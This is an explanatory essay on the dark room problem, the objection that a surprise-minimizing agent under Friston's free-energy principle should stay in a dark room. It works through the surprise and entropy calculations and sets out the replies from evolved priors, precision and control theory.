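# The dark room problem for surprise-minimizing agents

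## Surprise, models and free energy

The dark room problem is an objection to theories that animals, brains or artificial agents act to minimize surprise. If avoiding surprise were an agent's only aim, it should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, yet animals play, explore and look for food.

The usual target is the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London developed. Roughly, it is the claim that one can describe any system that keeps itself in existence as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy, and surprise along with it. The reasoning starts from what it takes to stay alive. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, observed that an animal can exist only in a small part of the range of states it might in principle be in. A fish has to be in water. Something must therefore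 hold the animal's states within bounds while its surroundings keep disturbing them. Since an animal meets its surroundings only through its senses, the three authors turned this into a claim about sensations: an animal that lasts must act so that the signals it receives are, on average, unsurprising. (The step from states to sensations needs senses that track the states well, and they left that to natural selection.)

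"Surprise" is a technical term here. An agent has a generative model, m, which is its probabilistic account of how its observations come about, and the surprise of an observation o is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

surprise of o = −log p(o | m)

Many authors call this quantity "surprisal". With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An observation with probability 1/4 carries −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, one with probability 1 carries none, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

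Surprise in this technical sense differs from the felt emotion, and McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn strongly against confusing the two. People can feel surprised by a fairly probable event, as in an example from the philosopher Andy Clark that Sims repeats in *The Problems with Prediction*. An elephant appears on stage during a magic show and the audience gasps, although such things are fairly probable at a magic show.

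### Two averages that are easy to confuse

Suppose a dark room always yields the observation "dark", while a street yields one of four sights (a bus, a cyclist, a dog or a busker), each a quarter of the time.

The entropy of a stream of observations is its average surprisal under the true frequencies f:

entropy = −Σ f(o) log f(o)

This is 0 bits for the room and 2 bits for the street. The calculation doesn't involve an agent and could be done entirely from the footage of a camera left running in each place.

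The average surprise under a model takes the frequencies from the world and the probabilities from the agent:

average surprise under m = −Σ f(o) log p(o | m)

Information theorists call this average the cross-entropy. It is never below the entropy, and the two are equal only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. The excess over the entropy measures how bad the fit is.

Suppose one agent has a "street model", which assigns "dark" a probability of 1/16 and each street sight 15/64. Another has a "room model", which assigns "dark" 15/16 and each street sight 1/64. For simplicity, the probabilities in both models don't depend on where the agent already is.

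| Place | Entropy | Average surprise, street model | Average surprise, room model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Street | 2 bits | 2.09 bits | 6 bits |

A dark room always has lower entropy than a more varied environment, but whether it also has lower average surprise depends on the model. Most of the dispute is about which of these quantities the theory refers to. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark write entropy as H(s) and average surprise as H(s | m), where s stands for sensations and m for the model, and Friston bases his answer on the difference. Schwartenbeck and colleagues go further in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), calling the problem a mere misapprehension about what "surprise" means.

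The critics are not entirely to blame for the confusion, because the early papers make it easy to fall into. In the 2009 derivation, Friston and colleagues treat the probability of a signal as the proportion of time that an agent of a given kind spends receiving it, so the average surprise is the entropy of the agent's sensations. Later in the same paper, the probabilities come from the agent's generative model, and Friston and colleagues stress that its equations need not match the ones that really produce the data. The two kinds of surprise can therefore differ, and an argument that creatures that persist keep one of them low does not automatically apply to the other.

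### Free energy as a bound on surprise

An agent usually cannot work out its own surprise. Observations have hidden causes, and to find the probability of an observation the agent would have to add up its probability over every cause that might have produced it. Variational free energy is a substitute. Let h stand for the hidden causes and let q(h) be the agent's current belief about them. Then:

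F = Σ q(h) log [ q(h) / p(o, h | m) ]

By the product rule, p(o, h | m) = p(h | o, m) × p(o | m), so

F = Σ q(h) log [ q(h) / p(h | o, m) ] − log p(o | m)

The last term is the surprise. The sum before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the agent's belief and the belief Bayes' rule gives from the evidence. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, so lowering F lowers an upper bound on surprise.

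An agent can lower F by changing its belief or by changing its input. Suppose the agent with the street model finds itself in the dark room. Its model contains two explanations for "dark": it has walked into an unlit room (joint probability 3/64), or there is a power cut (1/64). These add up to 1/16, the probability of "dark", so the surprise is 4 bits. If the agent considers the two explanations equally likely, F is about 4.21 bits. If it shifts to the correct belief, three to one in favour of the unlit room, F falls to 4 bits. To lower F further, the agent has to receive a different observation. If it walks out to the street and meets a cyclist, the surprise is 2.09 bits, and F can fall to that value. An agent with the room model could lower F by walking from the street into the dark room.

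This is the division of labour between perception and action in Friston's theory. A second way of writing F makes the role of action plainer:

F = divergence of q(h) from the prior p(h | m) − average of log p(o | h, m) under q

The prior here is the probability the model assigns to each cause before the present evidence arrives. If the belief is held fixed, action can affect only the second term, by producing observations that the belief makes probable. In the 2012 paper, Friston adds a slower route, in which learning and evolution change the model itself.

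McGregor and colleagues point out that minimizing free energy, F, is in general hardly easier than doing the exact Bayesian calculation, because it too involves a sum over all possible states of the world. The claim that free energy is computable while surprise is not therefore needs qualifying. Minimizing F becomes practical under further conditions, such as when the agent's beliefs take a simple mathematical form. This matters a good deal for building such an agent but less for the dark room problem, because the model determines which places have lower free energy.

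### Three claims under one roof

Discussions of the dark room problem often switch between the free-energy principle, predictive processing and active inference, but an objection that works against one may not work against another.

The free-energy principle is the most general. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, present it as an answer to what things must do if they exist, where a "thing" is any system with a statistical boundary and a characteristic set of states that it tends to return to. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in physics, since knowing that principle is not enough to know how to throw a ball. They argue that, as mathematics, the free-energy principle cannot be falsified. A theory that commits to a particular generative model for a particular creature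 can be, but much of its content comes from the model.

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and mismatches travel upward to correct the predictions. The brain also assigns each error signal a precision, which is the brain's confidence in that signal, so that noise does not overturn a well-founded belief. The theory might be false of real brains. Sims sorts versions of it by whether they cover only some perceptual processes, some perceptual and motor processes, everything the brain does, or all biological processes. The broadest version is the free-energy principle. The dark room problem does not arise for the version confined to perception, because that version does not explain why an agent goes anywhere.

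*Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* (2026), a review of the field, describes active inference as predictive processing, or the free-energy principle, applied to action. The review says active inference can be either a broad framework or, in detailed models of movement, a theory. Active inference is also a family of algorithms. McGregor and colleagues, for example, built an agent that lives on a ring of cells, detects a chemical with a one-bit sensor, and tries to move one way or the other with a one-bit motor. Many later programs compare whole plans by a score called expected free energy. This score includes a term for preferred outcomes, meaning the probability distribution over future observations that the agent acts to bring about. Such programs make the dark room more than a thought experiment, because researchers can put one in a simulated room and see whether it leaves.

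Sims treats the problem as several worries. One is that a surprise minimizer would avoid all stimulation. Another is that, even if it didn't, the motive to minimize surprise seems insufficient to explain play and exploration. A third is that the standard reply, which appeals to expectations built in by evolution, may save the theory only by removing its content.

### Where the objection came from

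Roboticists encountered this problem before it had a name. *Homeokinesis* (Der, Steinmetz and Pasemann, 1999) proposed a learning principle for machines that have no specific goal. *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity* (Der and Liebscher, undated, but citing work from 2001) then tried giving a robot the purely internal objective of keeping its own sensor readings predictable through its behavior. The robot, a miniature wheeled Khepera with eight infrared sensors, used the simplest model, which predicted that the next reading would equal the present one. Learning adjusted the controller to keep the squared change in the readings small. With its forward speed set externally, the robot learned within minutes to follow walls or to keep a table tennis ball steady in front of it.

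Without an imposed drive of that sort, doing nothing minimizes prediction error. Der and Liebscher describe this as a trivial solution common to objectives of this type. A robot at rest in still surroundings has constant readings and therefore no error. If a model assumes bell-curve noise of a fixed size, squared prediction error and surprise differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so this is very nearly the dark room problem in control engineering terms.

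Predictability alone had not made the robot move, so they changed the objective. Instead of predicting the next reading from the present one, the robot had to reconstruct the present reading from the next, and learning reduced the error in this reconstruction. Stable motions become unstable when run backward, and unstable ones become stable, so the new error is smaller where the robot's forward motion is unstable. Standing still therefore loses its advantage, and small disturbances are enough to start the robot moving.

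The image of the dark room was in print by July 2009, when Friston and colleagues reported that friends, on first hearing the theory, invariably reply that they should close their eyes "or head for a dark room" and stay there. Friston and colleagues half agreed, calling this a nice description of going to bed, but answered that it cannot last because hunger and thirst eventually intrude.

The first published criticism responded to a different paper, Friston's *The free-energy principle*, which also appeared in July 2009 and reviewed the theory for a wide readership in cognitive science. In a short comment, *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), Chris Thornton, who works on informatics at the University of Sussex, asked where the model comes from. In the theory, the brain matches its internal structure to the causes of its sensations. Thornton argued that nothing in the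 theory determines which causes the brain can represent, and that an agent seems able to acquire the right structure only if it already has it. Thornton also doubted that free energy explained anything that surprise did not.

Friston (2010), in *Some free energy puzzles resolved*, answered that the form of the model and its priors determine the range of causes, and that natural selection can be seen as optimizing that form. An agent can evaluate free energy but not surprise. The dark room appears in neither this reply nor the piece it answers, but the reply relies on evolved priors, as Friston's later replies would.

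The two opponents then wrote a paper together, with Clark as the third author. Their 2012 article, which calls the puzzle the "Dark-Room Problem", is a conversation between a theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark), patterned on the dialogue that opens Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity. In it, Thornton connects the old complaint about models to the dark room. He argues that if agents may interpret their sensations however they like, the dark room is no threat, but the claim that they reduce surprise then looks true by definition. If they don't interpret their sensations at all, and the probabilities are just the frequencies with which data arrive, the claim has content, but it implies that agents should go to the nearest dark room.

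## The case that a surprise minimizer should stay in the dark room

The objection is strongest against an agent that knows only how often it has met each observation. The agent keeps a tally and takes an observation's probability to be its share of the total. If the agent settles in the dark room, its tally eventually contains little but "dark", so the probability of "dark" approaches 1 and the surprise approaches 0 bits. If it settles in the street, where it sees four sights equally often, each sight has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits of surprise. More learning won't lower this figure, because the tally already matches the true frequencies and average surprise can't fall below the entropy. An agent that aims only to minimize surprise should therefore stay in the dark room.

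The agent's history can delay the move. Suppose it has made 100 observations in the street, 25 of each sight, and then looks into the room once. "Dark" now has a probability of 1/101 in its record, or about 6.7 bits of surprise, while each street sight still has about 2 bits. An agent that considers only its next observation will go back outside. But if a storm keeps it in, then after 26 dark observations "dark" is more frequent in its record than any single street sight, and the room has become the less surprising place. After 1,000, another moment of darkness carries 0.14 bits and each street sight about 5.5. An agent that plans far enough ahead will stay even without a storm, because the extra surprise of settling in, averaged over a long enough stay, shrinks toward zero, while the surprise of living in the street stays at about 2 bits per observation.

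Curiosity won't give this agent a reason to leave the room either. Exploring could make up for the surprise it causes if what the agent learned made its later observations less surprising, but the surprise of an observation cannot be less than zero, and in the room it is already close to zero.

In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford suggested that the cortex is in some sense striving to predict the world perfectly, and he compared that condition to Nirvana. *What do predictive coders want?*, by the philosopher Colin Klein (2018), credits this remark as the original formulation of the dark room problem, although Mumford offered it as an observation, not an objection. More recently, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded that "the point of perception and action is not just to reduce surprise", because the dark room really would smooth the flow of sensation but is biologically a dead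 end. A reviewer quotes the passage in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

### Thornton's dilemma

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton argues that giving the agent a richer model only replaces one problem with another. Suppose you arrive to watch a football match and find the players running around the edge of the pitch. The scene is surprising, but it stops being so if you decide that you are at an athletics meeting. How surprising the scene is depends on how you interpret it, and reducing surprise helps you only if your interpretation is suitable. If surprise reduction is also supposed to explain where suitable interpretations come from, the explanation is circular.

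Dropping interpretation altogether would remove the circularity, but it would also bring back the tally-keeping agent, which stays in the dark room. With unlimited freedom of interpretation, the hypothesis that agents reduce surprise fits any behavior and is true by definition.

To show how little the hypothesis alone rules out, Friston and colleagues have Thornton's character imagine four camera robots in a football stadium. All four minimize surprise and receive the same image, which has a blob of pink pixels in the top right corner. They differ only in how they assign probabilities.

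| Robot | Basis of its probabilities | Surprise at the blob | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on three-dimensional structures | Intermediate | Moves about to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | Statistics of the image, with all-blob images the least surprising | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | Texture among neighboring pixels | High | Wanders at random until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
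| MIN4 | Events much as people understand them, including the rules of football | Extremely high | Detects a pink elephant on the pitch and flees |

Clark's character objects that the choice is constrained, because if the robots had to survive and reproduce, selection would remove those with unhelpful ways of measuring surprise. Friston's character agrees, and adds that only one model will have the lowest average free energy. Clark's character replies that this comparison depends on the robots' task and the period over which free energy is averaged, and he can't see what in the theory fixes either. Friston's character thinks the theory fixes both. At this point all three accept that a surprise minimizer's behavior depends heavily on its model, but they disagree about whether the theory explains why it has that model.

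The dilemma also omits a third option between no model and any model you like, which is a model established on independent grounds. In the earlier example, an observer who already knew which agent had the street model and which had the room model could have predicted who would leave the dark room, and that prediction could have been wrong. The hypothesis is empty only when the sole evidence for an agent's model is the behavior the model is meant to explain.

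### Predicting hunger without acting on it

Bodily needs seem a good candidate for independent evidence, since physiologists can find out what an animal needs without watching where it goes. The blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?* gives the usual defense, which is that we don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely in the long run, so prediction error will rise if we stay in the room.

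Klein answers that hunger in the room is perfectly predictable. In a passage that the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Klein imagines lying there with eyes shut and predicting the signals without error: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Predicting hunger is different from being moved to act on it. The essay *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) similarly describes someone in a quiet corner whose "sad, simple predictions" of darkness, silence and lack of food all come true. Sun and Firestone stress that nobody doubts a hungry person would leave. The theory has to show that minimizing prediction error is what makes the person leave.

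The two sides use different probabilities. Suppose an animal is starving in one of every 1,024 observations across its life. Without other information, "starving" carries 10 bits of surprise. But given that the animal has eaten nothing for days and is lying in a room without food, the probability of "starving" may be close to 1 and the surprise close to zero. The better the animal's model is at forecasting from all the available evidence, the less starvation will surprise the animal. Hunger is surprising only if the model keeps predicting "well fed" despite the evidence. Such a prediction is often called optimistic because it is of a favorable state that comes about only if the animal acts.

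An optimistic prediction still doesn't guarantee action. Clark treats a thirsty person's desire for a glass of water as a prediction that they are drinking it, and says the mismatch between this prediction and their dry mouth drives them to drink. But Sun and Firestone point out that the person could also remove the mismatch by predicting that they won't drink, which may be much easier than finding water.

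Klein concludes that the solutions available within predictive coding, the error-correcting architecture on which predictive processing builds, are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The inadequacy is clearest when evidence cannot change the prediction at all. Someone with the fixed prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" could remove the error only by drinking. Yet people who learn that the water is unsafe don't drink it, and neither do people who are keeping a religious fast or staging a hunger strike. Also, if what we perceive is the brain's best current prediction, an animal that acts by predicting its goal should hallucinate having reached it. Klein, who credits this point to Wolfgang Schwartz, calls the result absurd and thinks that predicting actions instead of goal states would avoid it.

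The obvious repair is to add exceptions, but the computation then becomes unmanageable. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum reconstruct the argument in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). An agent with no separate measure of value must choose among actions using long conditional predictions of the form "when these conditions hold, I will do this, and when those hold, I will do that." With only 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Ordinary learning can't be relied on to supply the right predictions, because a long spell of thirst without drinking would count as evidence against "when I am thirsty, I drink" and might erase it. An agent with desires can adapt much more easily. In the contaminated-water case from Klein's *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), it leaves its other beliefs alone and comes to prefer bottled drinks to tap water.

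The million entries are a worst case. A well-organized model could cover many situations with a few general rules, and an agent with desires also has to work out what its options are worth. Defenders also deny that the predictions are fixed. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that changes in precision can create or dissolve goals, and they also discuss the hunger striker. That would explain how a prediction that normally drives behavior can stop doing so. It doesn't explain how the brain sets the right precision in each new situation, and if the brain uses a common scale to do this, critics could object that the scale measures desire.

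### Self-prediction and self-reinforcement

One reply is that if an agent predicts that it does not linger in dark rooms, staying in one produces prediction error and leaving removes it. Sun and Firestone accept that this reply works on its own terms, but they worry that the same reasoning would explain anything, and they compare it with a famous dispute about behaviorism.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all human behavior, including speech, by reinforcement, which is roughly the strengthening of behavior by rewarding consequences. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any apparent reward. Children imitate cars and airplanes, and adults talk to themselves or play music in private. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that it explains nothing to say that people play,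 say and read what they like "because" they find it reinforcing. According to Sun and Firestone, the claim that people reinforce themselves is either false, because talking to oneself isn't really rewarding, or trivially true of any behavior.

They see the same choice for self-prediction. Either we don't predict how long we will linger in rooms, which would make the account false, or every action comes with a matching prediction. In the second case, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. One of their examples is from a 2018 paper by Micah Allen and Friston, which attributes our seeking company to a prior that "brains don't like to be alone".

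The objection that self-prediction is false is weaker than the objection that it is empty. Sims notes that "prior belief" is a technical term for whatever performs top-down prediction, and need not be a belief that anyone could state. Asking people whether they expect to leave dark rooms would therefore give little evidence about whether they make that prediction. But a defender who relies on this definition needs another way to detect the prediction.

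The comparison holds up well on the question of emptiness. Chomsky allowed that "reinforcement" has a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments, where a researcher controls the food and can count lever presses, but he objected to extending the word to ordinary speech. "Prediction" can be stretched in the same way. In a perception experiment, a researcher can control what a subject has had the chance to learn, but nobody has that control over a person's prior that they will be generous. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) make a broader complaint in *Testable or bust*. They call predictive processing a universal modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, and conclude that it is a framework for building theories and not itself a unifying theory.

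The analogy may break down because defenders can say something about where a prediction comes from. Van de Cruys and colleagues list several ways a prediction can become precise enough to drive action. Some predictions about the body's internal balance are innate, habits gain precision through repetition, and children take on expectations from parents and peers. The claim about habits is testable, at least in principle. If it is right, someone who has taken the same route home a thousand times should find it harder to change than someone who has taken it ten times. Social learning is a looser explanation, because almost any aim has some admirers whom a person could have copied. Self-prediction escapes Chomsky's objection when researchers can trace the prediction to its source before they see the behavior, and so far that looks more promising for thirst than for poetry.

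Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, draws a different lesson from the history. Chomsky later accepted that a theory of syntax must fit what biology allows as well as generate the right sentences. By that standard, predictive processing isn't empty, because it makes the definite claim about mechanism that the signals travelling up the hierarchy carry only prediction errors.

Klein thinks correcting guesses from an error signal can take a lot of time or bandwidth. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal is a single bit, it can indicate only that the current guess is wrong, and a brain that tries a thousand equally likely candidates one at a time will need about 500 guesses on average. That delay would be more dangerous if the animal were a lion. If the signal instead gives the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it is as long as a description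 of the elephant, and the brain might as well send the description. Klein grants that the method can be worth the time or bandwidth, as in some motor control and in learning to represent ordinary visual scenes. But these cases don't show that a brain without desires, drives or reward signals could choose what to do quickly enough to survive.

### What the agent should seek instead

Sims divides the dark room problem into concerns about empirical content, which niche an agent will seek, and how it balances exploring with exploiting. A theorist can answer one of these concerns without resolving the others.

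Sims worries less than Thornton or Sun and Firestone about whether the free-energy principle has empirical content. Biologists tie an organ's function to natural selection almost by definition, yet hardly anyone denies that natural selection is an empirical theory about a causal process. Similarly, a free-energy principle that no observation could refute might still be useful by limiting which mechanisms researchers consider. This comparison doesn't answer Klein's complaint, in a passage that Sims quotes, that tautologies can give us reason to believe that something is so but can't explain why it happens. Klein allows that the principle might avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world, which Sims likens to a frictionless plane.

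The concern about niches is that a theory of motivation should explain why a given animal goes to the river, the canopy or the cave, not just why it avoids the dark room. Sims argues that learning from the surroundings can't fully explain this, because animals of different species can share the same surroundings and seek different things in them. Whatever makes one species seek darkness and another avoid it must come at least partly from the animal. But if the brain stores it as a prediction, the theory has to explain why contrary evidence doesn't erode it.

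Even an agent with a suitable niche might behave too timidly in it. Sims takes several examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. The first amphibian to leave the water should apparently have dived back in. A wolf drawn to its ancestors' usual condition should eat only its accustomed amount when deer suddenly become plentiful. A person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be improbable for her. In each case the valuable outcome is rare, so an agent that treats probable outcomes as desirable will pass it up.

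Play and thrill-seeking are even harder to explain as ways of minimizing surprise. Sun and Firestone doubt that roller coasters, dancing and poetry all lower prediction error later. They note that Clark, in *A nice surprise?* (2018), accepts that useful exploration doesn't fully explain why people leave dark rooms.

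## The reply from evolved expectations

Defenders of the free-energy principle answer that a dark room would greatly surprise most animals. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston and colleagues base this answer on the difference between entropy, which the room lowers, and average surprise, which depends on the agent's model. An agent that predicts a rich, stimulating environment will find the room surprising and leave at the first chance. The room offers low surprise "if, and only if" evolution or development has fitted the agent to live in it.

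Friston cites troglophiles, animals that have evolved to get around in dark caves. They keep their surprise low by staying in the dark, while a person would do so by leaving, so the reply can apply the same rule to both. Clark's character adds that even such a species would need a dark place with food in it.

To see how much an agent's choice depends on its prior, suppose that agents can choose between the dark room and the street with its four equally frequent sights, and that each goes wherever its average surprise will be lower. The agents differ only in the prior probability they give to "dark", and each divides the remaining probability equally among the street sights.

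| Prior on "dark" | Prior on each street sight | Surprise in the room | Average surprise in the street | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2475 | 6.64 bits | 2.01 bits | Street |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 1.74 bits | 2.51 bits | Room |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.15 bits | 5.32 bits | Room |

The agent with a prior of 0.01 leaves and the agent with a prior of 0.9 stays, although both follow the same rule. The agent with a prior of 0.3 is a problem for the reply. It expects street sights more than twice as often as darkness, yet it chooses the room, because the street's 0.7 is divided among four sights, each less probable than "dark". With four sights, an agent leaves only if its prior on "dark" is below one fifth. With 99 equally frequent sights, the threshold drops to one hundredth. So expecting a varied life spent mostly outdoors isn't enough to make an agent leave, and the more varied the life it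 expects, the lower its prior on "dark" must be.

Later active inference programs can avoid this result by scoring plans differently. Part of the score is "risk", which Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, describe as the divergence between the observations an agent expects under a plan and those its model leads it to expect in general. For the agent with a prior of 0.3, the divergence is 0.51 bits for the street and 1.74 bits for the room, so the agent goes out. But this agent is trying to match a whole distribution, including its variety, which isn't the same as minimizing surprise.

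The original rule works better for quantities that an animal must keep within a narrow range. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, use the example of core body temperature. Relative to a probability distribution that peaks around 37 °C, a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C is very surprising, and it is also a sign of danger. An animal that keeps its surprise low relative to this distribution will regulate its temperature. Similarly, a mouse has to treat the fleeting shadow of a diving bird as improbable and keep away from places where birds can see it. (For the mouse, a dark hole is often a good choice.)

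An animal can have these expectations without thinking about rooms. In the dialogue's closing summary, Clark's character takes "model" to include an animal's body and the layout of its nervous system as well as the way it interprets things. Friston's character gives the example of photoreceptors, which respond only to certain wavelengths and so have a built-in assumption about the surrounding light.

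Friston's character also says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and calls the tautology deliberate. It copies one in natural selection, where an organism exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists. Klein objects, in a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, that existing differs from being well adapted. Selection needs some existing organisms to be fitter than others, and an animal made sterile by a change in its environment still exists. The difference matters because selection favors expectations that lead to offspring. An animal that spends a long, safe life in a burrow and never mates has kept its surprise low, but it won't pass on its preference for burrows. It is also disputed whether selection is part of the free-energy principle or supplies the priors from outside it.

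### Why the agent doesn't get used to the dark

Friston compares the dark room to an empty football ground. The sensory entropy is low, but someone who came to see a match will be surprised until they find an explanation, such as having turned up a day early. Once they believe that, they can sit in the silent stand for an hour without being surprised. Someone in a dark room might adjust in the same way.

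The dialogue strengthens this worry. Friston's character answers the charge of circularity by saying that an agent can compare its surprise under different models and select the best one. If the agent did this inside the dark room, it would select a model that expects darkness, and would then have no reason to leave. Suppose the agent starts with a model whose prior on "dark" is 0.01, and gives one chance in a million to a model whose prior is 0.9. Each dark observation is 90 times more probable under the second model, so if the observations are independent, four of them make that model more probable than the first, at about 66 to 1.

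The reply therefore depends on optimistic predictions that persist despite contrary evidence until the agent acts. Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of an animal whose body keeps predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine. They borrow William James's idea that the evidence for a belief sometimes becomes available only to someone who has already adopted it. An animal that waited for signs of food before it expected to eat might never start looking. But an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and becomes less confident in its later predictions.

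Such a prediction can persist despite contrary evidence because it is precise. The agent's belief settles between the prediction and the evidence, closer to whichever is more precise. Suppose an animal predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and its sensors read 35 °C. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the reading, and the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the belief settles at 36.8 °C. That leaves a gap of 1.8 degrees between belief and reading, which the animal can close by warming itself up. If the prediction is only one ninth as precise as the reading, the belief settles at 35.2 °C. The gap is then 0.2 degrees, which leaves little for action to correct.

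Placebo research gives this account some experimental support. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite evidence that a confident expectation of pain relief has effects as far down as the spinal cord, and that these effects vary when experimenters manipulate how confident people are. The manipulation is valuable because it controls confidence independently of the response. But the evidence shows only that a confident prediction can change how the body handles pain, not that predicting a full stomach makes anyone look for food.

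The hunger striker is a harder case. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than expectations about the body. The striker still has a bodily expectation of food, but another expectation, perhaps that one doesn't eat until the government gives way, now has more control over behavior. They deny that expectations have a fixed ranking with survival at the top. The account can therefore cover martyrs, but if precision can put a cause above eating for one prisoner and below it for another, researchers need a way to measure precision that doesn't depend on whether the prisoner eats.

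Fisher and Hohwy, who also defend the free-energy principle, think "optimistic" is the wrong word. By this definition, an animal that sought out dark rooms would also be an optimist, because it would expect to reach its characteristic states there. They reserve the word for the bias psychologists measure, in which people overestimate the chance of good outcomes and revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Researchers have found related biases in many animals, including rats, sheep and bees. However, these biased forecasts still respond to evidence, while the starving animal needs a prediction that days without food can't weaken.

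Fisher and Hohwy offer another explanation of why the agent leaves. The agent believes that conditions become more volatile over time, so it grows less confident in any settled belief. The dark room gradually comes to seem uncertain, and the agent moves on in the hope that another place will be safe for a while. But the same reasoning would also make the agent leave the street, and it would apparently make cave animals leave their caves. It also depends on a belief in growing volatility that a perfectly steady room would contradict at every moment.

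### Expectations as set points

Control theory offers a simpler way to understand a prediction that doesn't change in response to evidence. A thermostat set to 20 °C compares that setting with the room's temperature and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The setting, or set point, is a target rather than a forecast. If the thermostat adjusted the setting to predict the room's temperature accurately, the setting would drift down to match the cold room and the heating would stay off.

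Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and reached a similar diagnosis. They blame the paradox mainly on the belief, inherited from traditional theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world. Their earlier paper, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), describes a simple light-seeking agent that behaves adaptively even though its model bears little resemblance to its environment.

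That diagnosis is hard to reconcile with part of Friston's own reply. In the dialogue, Friston's character says that the agent will become an optimal, if approximate, model of its environment, and cites a theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. But a thermostat set to 20 °C is a poor model of a cold house. Friston could answer that evolution fits an animal to its usual niche, not to whichever room it is in. Even so, the model must also specify the conditions the agent needs in order to exist. The textbook *Active Inference*, in a passage that Fisher and Hohwy quote, warns that an agent whose model only copied the outside world would drift along with it toward disorder.

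The mathematical review *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) treats action as control in this sense. Perception can't satisfy certain expectations, so the organism has to act on the world until its actual path comes close to the desired one. A blog post, *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control*, applies William Powers's perceptual control theory to the dark room. The theory explains behavior as a way of holding perceptions at chosen levels. A driver, for instance, keeps the speedometer at a chosen speed by adjusting the pedal for hills and wind. People have set points above zero for food, activity and company, so they gain nothing by lying motionless in the dark.

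On this reading, the reply is hard to fault as engineering, because it explains why the agent leaves the room and why a long stay there doesn't change its aims. But "expectation" now means a target, and the mathematical review itself says that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires. Critics ask whether these expectations are anything more than desires.

### Klein's dilemma about revision

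But people's targets change, which creates a dilemma in Klein's example of contaminated water. As Junker and colleagues describe it, the prediction that makes a thirsty person drink must be effectively unrevisable, but it must also be open to change if the person is to stop on hearing that the water is contaminated. Klein builds on the philosopher David Lewis's claim that any values can go with any beliefs. People sometimes lack common desires or have unusual ones, and knowing what someone believes doesn't settle what they want.

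Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that goals vary in how far they resist evidence. A child may see herself as a math whiz and work to live up to that. If she finds that she isn't very good at math, she lowers her expectations, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. The direction of fit, meaning whether she revises an expectation or acts to make it true, can change depending on how confident she is that she can reach the expected state through her own actions.

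Bruineberg and colleagues express this idea of degrees mathematically by treating an agent's confidence in a prior as a number of imaginary past observations. Suppose a prior assigns 0.01 to "dark" and 0.2475 to each street sight. If it rests on 100 imaginary observations, "dark" becomes more probable than any single street sight after 24 real observations of darkness. If it rests on 100,000, this takes 23,751 real observations. A prediction backed by enough imaginary observations could drive behavior for years and still be revisable in principle.

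This weakens the claim that a prediction has to be either fixed or open to learning, but it doesn't explain how a person who hears about the contaminated water can change their behavior within seconds, after a lifetime of safe drinking. A better answer separates ends from means. The body's prediction that it will be well hydrated can stay fixed, while the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink from the tap" is learned and easy to change. News of the contamination alters what the agent expects to happen if it drinks from the tap, and the agent looks for another way to satisfy the same bodily prediction. Klein's example fits this arrangement quite well, but fasting and hunger strikes do not, because there the bodily prediction no longer controls what the person does.

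For those cases, Van de Cruys and colleagues say that expectations about when to act and when to update are part of the generative model. The dilemma then applies to these expectations too. If evidence can change them, the starving animal might learn to stop acting on its hunger. Otherwise, they must already contain suitable instructions for fasts, hunger strikes and whatever else might come up.

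One early simulation, from 2009 work by Friston and two co-authors, avoided the difficulty by training its agent first. According to Junker and colleagues, the researchers showed the agent the correct sequence of events in a controlled environment where it couldn't intervene. They then let it act, and it made its observations match what it had learned. Its predictions could therefore be revised during training and worked as goals afterward. Animals don't have this advantage, since they have to learn and act in the same world at the same time. The agent's optimism also came from training that its designers chose.

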